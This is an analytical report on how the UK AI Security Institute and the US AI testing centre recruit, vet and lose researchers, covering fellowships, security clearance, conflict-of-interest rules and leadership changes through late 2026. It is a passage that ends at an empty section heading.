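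His point about transparency was better supported. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered four agencies. Visitors made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce in any year from 2016 to 2020. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked complete and accurate data on the programme and couldn't tell how often the whole government used it. GAO recommended a process for collecting the data, but OPM disagreed. Agencies have to report their postings to OPM only when it asks.

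### Fellowships

Cruz's complaint about salaries applies better to externally funded fellowships than to Buchanan. Horizon, for example, pays its fellows, so a federal agency or congressional office gets a specialist at little or no cost. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which outside organisations can use to place staff they pay.

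A funder can have some influence without instructing fellows, because the programme chooses whom to train and put forward, and the host picks from that group. If the programme prefers applicants who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, a congressional office with no view on those risks could end up with an adviser who worries about them. The office can still ignore the advice, and without the fellowship it might have had no AI specialist.

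Federal ethics law gives some protection. The criminal provisions that OPM lists as covering borrowed staff include bans on disclosing confidential information and on taking part in matters in which they, their close family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. These provisions work well for a fellow who owns shares in an AI company, but less well for one whose employer depends on a donor who owns such shares, because the donor's investment isn't the fellow's and may not be the employer's either.

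OPM's list also includes a ban on receiving a salary from outside government for government work. The ban seems to conflict with an act that lets universities keep paying the people they lend, so it presumably applies only to payments outside the agreed terms.

### Joint posts and advisers

A university researcher may be able to work for a government agency without leaving the university. The American act permits part-time and intermittent postings, so a professor could spend two days a week at an agency and the rest on campus. OPM lets agencies count some private consulting income as part of a professor's academic pay when they calculate the costs. The British arrangements are less uniform. The UK institute uses secondments and consulting contracts, and people on these terms can receive different benefits from its own employees.

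Its ordinary research posts leave little time for a second job. The August 2026 advert specified at least nine working days a fortnight and three days a week in the London office. One free day a fortnight might be enough to supervise a doctoral student, but not to run a university laboratory. Academics who want to keep a substantial university role would need different terms, as Jade Leung has for her part-time fellowship at Stanford.

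Advisers can have even more freedom. In January 2025 a minister told Parliament that Matt Clifford had been "directly appointed" as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser and that the role was unpaid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Direct appointment lets a minister bring in someone with a demanding career elsewhere. But an unpaid adviser needs another source of income, so outside interests are almost unavoidable and the rules for handling them matter more.

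### Vetting, residence and citizenship

In Britain, each department decides what vetting its posts need. The official guidance, *National security vetting*, describes several levels. All civil servants must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. A Counter Terrorist Check adds a security questionnaire and a search of the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service.

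Security Check (SC) clearance is for people who regularly use SECRET material, and it adds a check of their credit history. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. An investigating officer interviews the candidate at length and talks to referees, and vetting staff review the candidate's finances in full. A very small number of posts require an enhanced form of DV.

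Applicants don't need to hold a clearance already, because the institute sponsors them, but they do need to have lived in Britain for long enough. The institute's general guidance is at least two years of recent residence for the Counter Terrorist Check or SC, and at least ten for DV. The August 2026 advert, for work on AI models used in biology, required DV and had a stricter residence rule for SC, under which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

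A Canadian who moved to London in January 2023 to work at Google DeepMind would, by December 2026, have lived in Britain long enough for Security Check (SC) clearance under the general guidance. But they would not normally meet the biology post's residence requirement until 2028 for SC and about 2033 for Developed Vetting (DV). Citizenship might still be a problem then, since an earlier advert from the AI Security Institute described DV as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

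Before clearance is considered, applicants for non-technical jobs generally need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another qualifying status. An American policy researcher at OpenAI could therefore be ineligible for a policy job even though an American engineer from the same company qualified for a technical one.

Clearance rules also affect who does what inside the institute. A former GCHQ officer has probably held DV clearance for years, while a machine-learning researcher who recently came from abroad may wait a decade to become eligible. If a project depends on secret intelligence about attackers, only the officer can join it, even if the researcher understands the AI model far better. Managers have to find a cleared person with enough technical skill or divide the work so that some of it stays unclassified.

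### Shares in a former employer

Lab employees often hold shares or options, which can be worth more than several years of a government salary. Under US conflict-of-interest law, a researcher who moves to the US centre and keeps shares in their former lab ordinarily couldn't take part in a safety test of its models, because a poor result could delay the lab's next model and reduce the value of the shares.

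A researcher who owns shares in a former employer can sell them, although this can be difficult if the company is private. Otherwise the researcher can stay out of any work that affects that company. This may defeat the purpose of the hire, since the government probably wanted someone who knew that lab's models. The rule does least harm when a testing body has enough staff to assign its former OpenAI employees to Anthropic's models and its former Anthropic employees to OpenAI's. Even then, a conflict of interest can remain, because bad news for one lab can be good news for its rivals.

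Conflict-of-interest rules and security vetting cover different risks. DV includes a review of the assets, debts, income and spending of a candidate and any spouse or partner, which helps show whether the candidate could be open to bribery or pressure. A researcher with no debts and a large holding of lab shares might pass that review easily and still be a poor choice to judge the lab's products.

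### Rules for people who leave

British officials remain subject to the Business Appointment Rules after they leave. According to the government's summary, *Business appointment rules*, the rules are meant to prevent jobs that look like rewards for past favours, improper use of sensitive information or government contacts, and unfair criticism of former officials' integrity. *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* sets the period at one year for staff at grade 6 (just below the senior civil service) or lower, and two years for those in the senior grades.

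An official who wants to join a lab may have to apply for approval first. Reviewers can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a waiting period of up to two years. The most senior officials also normally face a two-year ban on lobbying the government for their new employer. However, reviewers may permit contact that is an integral part of the employer's normal business, according to the Civil Service Commission's *CSC Bars Glossary* (2025). A former director who joined Anthropic might therefore be able to discuss a routine model test with the institute, but would still be barred from asking ministers to change the law.

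Most decisions are made out of public view. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on former ministers and the most senior officials until it closed in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission then took over the cases of officials at director general level and above, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over those of ministers. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) states that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, and a typical researcher at the UK institute would be in that majority. *Machinery of Government changes* records the institute's move in July 2026 from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for the rules.

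*The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that the committee's last chair, Isabel Doverty, thought the new structure was not enough and wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments. According to *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026), the Commission began reviewing how the rules work for the most senior officials in April 2026. It also started its first audit of how departments handle junior officials, which matters more for technical researchers.

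### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford's difficulty in 2026 came from planning to hold two jobs at once. He had chaired ARIA, the public research agency, for four years when Anthropic hired him to manage its relations with governments outside North America. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers.

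Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told the Commons science committee that officials had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and if ARIA's information did not reach the company. The department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official, approved the terms.

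Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked the government whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage through recusal (withdrawal from particular decisions). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. The Next Web noted that no one had alleged he did anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic said he had been kept away from their commercial dealings.

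The Next Web reported that Clifford said the Secretary of State had asked him to stay until 6 November. McDonald agreed to the delay under tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who followed this rule strictly for years might have to miss much of the agency's work. This is a practical reason not to rely on recusal for someone at the top of an organisation, even if they are honest.

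The arrangement had been approved through the formal process, but it lasted less than a week after becoming public. In his reply to Onwurah, McDonald described the safeguards in detail but did not say when a conflict would be too great for recusal. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked more broadly whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and major technology companies. McDonald told Onwurah only that officials would look at ways to strengthen how his own department handles conflicts of interest.

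## Researchers in the UK AI Security Institute

The British government began hiring AI safety researchers in 2023, before it had special rules for recruiting them. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair a new AI taskforce, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD in April to join. After 11 weeks, the taskforce announced in its first progress report that its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and seven weeks later the total was 150.

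The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and kept growing.

| Date | Reported size of the research team |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher with 3 years of experience |
| September 2023 | More than 50 years of collective experience |
| October 2023 | 150 years of collective experience |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

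### What "years of experience" measures

Hogarth promised to track the team's total experience so that people could hold the taskforce to account. The taskforce's first problem was that the department had almost nobody who had worked on advanced AI, so experience was a better measure than headcount, which counts new graduates and veterans equally.

However, the taskforce never defined a year of frontier AI experience, so it is unclear whether a doctorate counts, or whether a professor who works there part-time counts in full. A total of 150 years could mean fifteen people with ten years each or fifty people with three years each. The total also rises without hiring, because a team of 30 gains 30 years of experience for every year it stays together.

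Experienced researchers may also lack skills the job requires. Someone who has spent five years making language models more capable may never have tested whether one could help a person make biological weapons. The total isn't broken down by where people came from, so it can't show how many left a lab.

The institute later switched to headcounts. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) listed more than 30 researchers, and its job adverts now list over 100. Nobody can convert the early totals into headcounts, so the team's growth between October 2023 and May 2024 is unknown.

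### The first recruits

The first report from the taskforce named five previous employers of the taskforce's researchers. DeepMind and Microsoft are companies. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety are nonprofits that work on severe risks from AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a university research group with similar concerns.

Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became the institute's research director and remained an associate professor at the university. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on alignment, helped plan the research before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, joined to work on AI's effects on society.

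The taskforce relied on outside organisations for much of its early expertise. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit they had founded. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, ran a joint project on cybersecurity while at the consultancy Trail of Bits. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves, helped assess risks before the summit. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

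Many of these people had worked on catastrophic risks for years, but the Prime Minister had already told the taskforce to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, so the recruits probably didn't introduce the concern. They are more likely to have influenced which tests the government ran and how, since no one else in the department knew how to run them. Chowdhury's arrival shows that the taskforce hired people with different views of what could go wrong.

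### Why hiring was hard

Persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the team, according to the second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Pay in machine learning had "ballooned", and researchers also valued the prestige of the leading AI organisations and how much they could learn there. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The mission was to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

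Hogarth also tried to remove some practical reasons for staying at a lab. Several companies had promised early access to their models, and the government was paying for a supercomputer in Bristol that the researchers could use. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he learned that AI researchers had, without the taskforce's knowledge, been urging their contacts to join it. This kind of help is valuable to a new organisation with no reputation, but it also tends to bring in people who already know and agree with one another.

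Civil service hiring rules were another problem. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The institute's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission, which regulates recruitment, can allow exceptions.

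In a pilot, the commission gave the institute "class approvals", which allow several appointments of a particular kind without open competition or a separate application for each. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission later expanded the pilot and offered the same approach to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute hired under such exceptions at senior pay or grade, with notices dated from April to October 2025. They included the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and several engineers. The list omits anyone whose name the government withheld for confidentiality, and it does not give previous employers.

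All 15 had temporary appointments approved for 24 months. A fixed term may appeal to a lab researcher who wants to try government without committing a career to it. It also means that the institute must regularly replace people or find another basis for keeping them. The approval for its head of alignment, Benjamin Hilton, dates from April 2025, so it would expire around spring 2027.

### Security officials on the advisory board

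National security officials were involved from the beginning. The taskforce's first report named seven members of its advisory board:

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal |
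| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board and chair of ARIA |

Security officials outnumbered AI researchers by three to two. Hogarth said this was because several of the risks from frontier models touched on national security. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the document that set up the institute later that year, also put both safety and security within the institute's scope.

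The board shows that the government wanted researchers and security officials to talk to each other, but its members only gave advice. The taskforce's first two reports do not record what the members recommended or whether anyone followed their advice. The board's membership does suggest that security officials were involved early, rather than arriving later and taking over a body that researchers had built for other purposes.

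### From Ilott to Beaumont to de Zoete

No AI safety researcher has been director of the institute. Ollie Ilott, the first director, was a civil servant who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and worked on Brexit and the pandemic. Hogarth valued his skill at building teams. In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI in the science department and remained responsible for the institute, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

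Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced him that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had worked in government since 2007 and had just begun a policy fellowship at Cambridge. His official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions running an AI research lab and leading during major terrorist incidents.

Transformer wrote that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and called it a step "away from safety".

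The evidence for Hersey's claim is weak. The government had put "Security" in the institute's name seven months before Beaumont arrived, so he can't have caused that change. The institute also kept funding alignment research while he was in charge. By June 2026 its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, according to the institute's job advert *Chief Research Officer*. Beaumont may have changed the institute's priorities in less visible ways, or strengthened its links with the intelligence agencies, but his appointment alone isn't evidence that he did.

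He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. GCHQ regained a senior official who had worked with the institute's researchers for about a year and knew which of them to contact. There is no public information on whether the agency has used this knowledge.

His successor, Henry de Zoete, had a political and business background. He had been an adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He also founded a technology company. As Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led the work to set up the institute, and in March 2026 he returned to government as a part-time adviser in the science department. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also lists a visiting fellowship at an Oxford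 AI governance programme.

UKTN reported that Nate Burnikell would join the institute alongside him as chief strategy officer, but Burnikell had been there from the start. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, states that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director.

### Geoffrey Irving's arrival

Geoffrey Irving is the best-documented case of a senior lab researcher who joined the institute and later left. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before accepting a job as the institute's research director in December 2023. He started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist.

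*Why I joined AISI* gives Irving's two main reasons. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so society needed to know about the risks in time to act on them. He also thought that very few senior researchers did technical work to help governments and companies coordinate, and that he could achieve more at AISI than on another lab safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to go.

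Irving was also uneasy about his work at the labs, because safety research there makes models safer but can also speed up AI development. He believed the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but found it uncomfortable to live with that trade-off every day. He called working for the government "a personal relief".

Irving's early months provide some evidence that a newcomer can change what an institution works on. Most of the institute's technical work at the time was testing models for dangerous abilities and checking their safeguards. Before joining, Irving asked what would be left for him to do. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard.

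Soon after Irving arrived, the institute started a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. He worked mainly on safety cases for loss of control. The timing and the specific method suggest that he influenced the decision. But this account comes from Irving himself, and colleagues may already have wanted such a team and hired him to build it.

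His job also changed. In *Reflections on AISI*, the 2026 essay announcing his departure, he estimated that he at first spent about 80% of his time advising on safety cases and 20% on broader questions. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% on work across most of the institute's research teams. Some of his advice went directly into policy. In his first few days, he worked on the wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises AI companies made in 2024.

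### Why he left, and what he had changed his mind about

Irving left because he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons. He called the institute his favourite job to date and agreed to remain an adviser. He did not complain about its renaming or about security officials, so his departure is no evidence that the institute had turned against safety research.

He had, however, changed his mind about where safety research could be done. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was largely giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the newest models and enormous computing resources. In 2026 he called this "a bad take".

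He still thinks some research is easiest at a lab, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. But he came to believe that people at labs can easily mistake this research for the important part of the field, and that shared culture and "a dose of groupthink" keep their safety teams to a fairly narrow set of approaches.

Theory is his main example. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the labs used to be somewhat dismissive of theoretical work and now say they want to do it, but still don't. He also conceded that some experiments he has in mind would be easier at a lab.

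Some of Irving's disagreement with the labs predates his time in government. He recalled arguing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, about whether a model trained to behave well would still do so once it became far more capable. Amodei expected that it would, and Irving doubted it. His years at the institute seem to have changed his view of where to work on the problem more than his view of the problem.

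His new nonprofit, Resolution, was first called Sequent. It aims to use mathematical theory, experiments and automated research to find stronger reasons for confidence that a superintelligent AI would be safe. *Import AI 461* reported its launch in June (Clark, 2026). The founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team and several people from Timaeus, an alignment research group. Other alignment researchers from the institute also joined.

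The founders considered joining an existing lab, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed independent partly because they might find that alignment is extremely difficult, and it would be easier to say so loudly from outside a lab. They also worried that a lab would pull them towards more urgent work on current models.

Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which is about the size of the institute's whole technical staff in 2025 by McAleese's estimate. It planned to raise an initial $100–150 million, compared with the institute's budget of £66 million a year. The founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

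### Other people who left

A handful of other departures are also public.

| Person | Work at the institute | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Policy adviser and co-creator | None announced when he left |
| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser | Constellation Institute, a US safety nonprofit |
| Tom Reed | Pre-deployment testing | GovAI, then 80,000 Hours |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | Chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation |

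Rajkumar, once the department's only frontier AI researcher, left the civil service in 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Goebelbecker had worked with the institute's executives on strategy for two years before the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that she would take over in October 2026.

None of these people, nor any of the alignment team members who joined Resolution, is known to have gone straight to a frontier lab. But an engineer's move to a lab may not be publicised, so the labs could still be taking more staff than the nonprofits. The list does show that nonprofits compete with the institute for staff.

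Wallich has spoken the most openly about the job's frustrations. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he mentioned rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep foreign experts out of secret discussions. He also argued that hiding candidates' names and using standard interview panels can make rare technical talent harder to spot. Even so, he thought the institute had shown that its mission could attract strong researchers.

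### What attracts researchers, and how far the institute depends on them

The institute has offered researchers access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines, direct contact with ministers and the chance to keep doing serious research. By 2026 it was advertising "direct lines to No. 10" to potential recruits to its Misuse Red Team. Irving thought success had also made the job easier, because officials tend to allow more freedom when they see good results.

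This explanation relies heavily on people who accepted the job and on the institute's recruitment material. Researchers who turned it down might give more weight to pay or location. Irving also wrote his farewell partly to recruit his replacement.

The institute's early access to models is less secure than some of its other attractions because it depends on the labs and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days. A longer interruption would remove one of the main reasons for a lab researcher to join.

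Irving wrote that the institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. This points to a recruitment problem, because a rich nonprofit can offer the same independence in Berkeley, without civil service rules. The institute's strongest advantage is therefore its place in government, which matters most to people who want to advise ministers or test models before release, and may matter less to alignment theorists.

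Three of the five leaders named on the institute's website while Beaumont was in charge (Beaumont, Irving and Leung) had given up their full-time posts there by October 2026. Leung had already been dividing her attention for a year. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain, according to the Cabinet Office.

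Officials have provided most of the institute's continuity. Burnikell has worked there since 2023. De Zoete helped create it, and Ilott, who now runs the government's AI Taskforce, was its first director. Between them, they know how the institute works, who its partners are and why it made its early decisions. Losing one scientist is unlikely to threaten the institute's survival while they remain.

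Individual research programmes are more vulnerable to departures. When Irving left, the alignment team also lost several of his colleagues, who presumably took much of what they knew about unfinished projects. Funding for outside alignment research can continue without them, but someone still has to judge the quality of the proposals.

The government seems to know that researchers like Irving are hard to replace. In June 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer to lead the AI Security Institute jointly with the director, at a salary of £230,000 to £240,000. *Director AISI*, an advert from the institute the same month, offered at most £162,500. The chief research officer would need a record of original work on frontier AI, experience of running large teams, and enough standing to deal with both ministers and the heads of labs. Few people have all of these, and most of them probably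 already work at a lab or run their own organisation. That autumn the institute was still inviting research directors to express an interest, and also had a vacancy for someone to lead part of its alignment work.

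## Researchers in the US testing centre

The US centre has been much less stable than the UK institute. Since early 2024 it has operated under two presidents and had three names, and the government has chosen at least three directors. One lasted a few days and another three months. The post was still vacant in November 2026.

### The first leadership team

The Commerce Department created the centre, as the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. It put the institute inside NIST, which mainly works on measurement and technical standards. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named a director and a chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She added five more leaders in April, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion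 of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Person | Role in 2024 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Economic policy adviser at the White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's chief AI adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California, earlier DARPA and IARPA |
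| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer | Another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist, on leave |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI office |

Going by these announcements, Christiano was the only one of the seven who had worked at a frontier lab. Russell had spent more than a decade in government, managing research programmes at DARPA and IARPA, which fund work for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. As in Britain, the centre had people with security experience from the start.

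Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He also started a project, later the nonprofit METR, to test frontier models from outside the labs. Before joining the US centre, he sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce.

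His new job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. President Biden had already set that focus in his executive order of autumn 2023, which gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An alignment researcher therefore took over a programme whose main subject was already chosen, and he had more room to influence how the centre tested than what it tested for.

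### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics say this draws attention away from harms measurable now, such as bias and misinformation. One source also alleged that the Commerce Department had rushed his hiring, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

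The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources, did not say whether they worked at NIST, and named nobody who had threatened to leave. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes Ars Technica, which described the objections as rumours when the appointment became official in April and traced them to the same two sources.

It is still quite plausible that some scientists were unhappy. In December 2023, House members from both parties had complained that NIST was not being transparent about research grants for the new institute, including a possible grant to RAND, which had its own links to effective altruism. Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that he understood the apprehension, because NIST was used to careful measurement and had never tested for hypothetical risks from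 general-purpose models. But he also thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that the executive order required, and he saw quick hiring as a good thing because the order set tight deadlines.

Kaushik's point about measurement is the strongest version of the objection, and it would apply to any head of AI safety. Someone had to test for dangers that had not yet appeared, and NIST's usual methods didn't cover them. Christiano's links to a movement are weak evidence about the quality of his tests.

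### Who stayed after January 2025

Soon after taking office in January 2025, the Trump administration pushed out most of the AI specialists whom agencies across the government had hired under Biden, according to an article excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). Many had worked on practical projects, such as shortening waits for Social Security. Agencies were soon looking for workers with the same skills, according to the article. It doesn't cover the testing centre separately, so it isn't evidence of how many people the centre lost.

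Among the leaders whose later careers are public, Kelly took a job at Anthropic and Reich had a Stanford professorship to return to. Christiano, the supposed cause of the revolt, stayed on under the new administration. His website lists him as a former technical lead of both the AI Safety Institute and its renamed successor. He now describes himself as an adviser to the successor and executive director of the Alignment Research Center.

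Although the press had called him an "AI doomer", he kept a senior technical role through a change of president and a change in the centre's name, so the new administration did not remove everyone associated with AI safety. He may have been hard to replace, or officials may have paid little attention to a small unit inside NIST until 2026.

### Two new names

The first renaming took place in June 2025. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep "safety" in the title. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same duties as before. The name that Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, eventually announced was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

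Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. This description was odd because the body had no power to regulate anyone. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and kept the centre where it was. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Advocates have a reason to describe a change they can't stop as a continuation, but the draft that Axios reported supports MacKenzie's reading.

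The second renaming has even less to do with the centre's work. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), took its present title in the same period, and CAISI became CAISSI. The new name is not evidence that the centre now studies superintelligent systems in particular.

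### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns as the centre's director. Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. He would probably have been the first researcher from a frontier lab to lead either country's testing body, but within days he no longer had the job.

According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he held the post for four days.

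The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave the centre, but the site later withdrew that wording.

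The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started, though in his first four days he may well have been both in the job and still onboarding. The department gave no reason for his removal. The Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News that November, wrote that the centre's director "was hired and then fired within days".

The Post's explanation also fits the circumstances. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting in court. On 17 April, shortly before the reports about Burns, the Washington Examiner had published its story about a Biden adviser whose recruits pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. There is no evidence that the story affected Burns's case, but it shows that a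 link to Anthropic had become a political accusation.

It is harder to explain why the White House found out so late, since Burns listed the Anthropic job on his LinkedIn profile. The people who chose him almost certainly knew about it and may have counted it in his favour. If the Post is right, others in the same administration saw it as a reason to disqualify him. The government was also inconsistent in avoiding Anthropic. According to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, the NSA was then using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

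### Chris Fall

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and led national security work at the White House science office, MeriTalk reported. He had then spent nearly four years as vice-president for applied sciences at MITRE, a research nonprofit. None of these jobs involved building frontier models, but they would have taught him how the defence and science agencies work.

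Chris Fall took over a centre with limited influence. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to take down its two most advanced models. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Lutnick then discussed access to advanced models with foreign governments while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also held technical meetings and disagreed with the Treasury secretary over how involved the Treasury should be. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *US AI safety agency head Chris Fall resigns after three months* noted that the list of participants included the centre's parent, the Commerce Department, but not the centre itself.

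Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, the department had presented him as the centre's next director and mentioned no time limit. If he was always a stopgap, the department had dropped a specialist who might have stayed for years in favour of someone it expected to replace within months.

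Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier and has done both jobs since. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but there was still none on 8 November, 16 weeks later. Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third head of the centre to leave in about a year, though its article names only him and Burns.

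### Christiano and the OpenAI board

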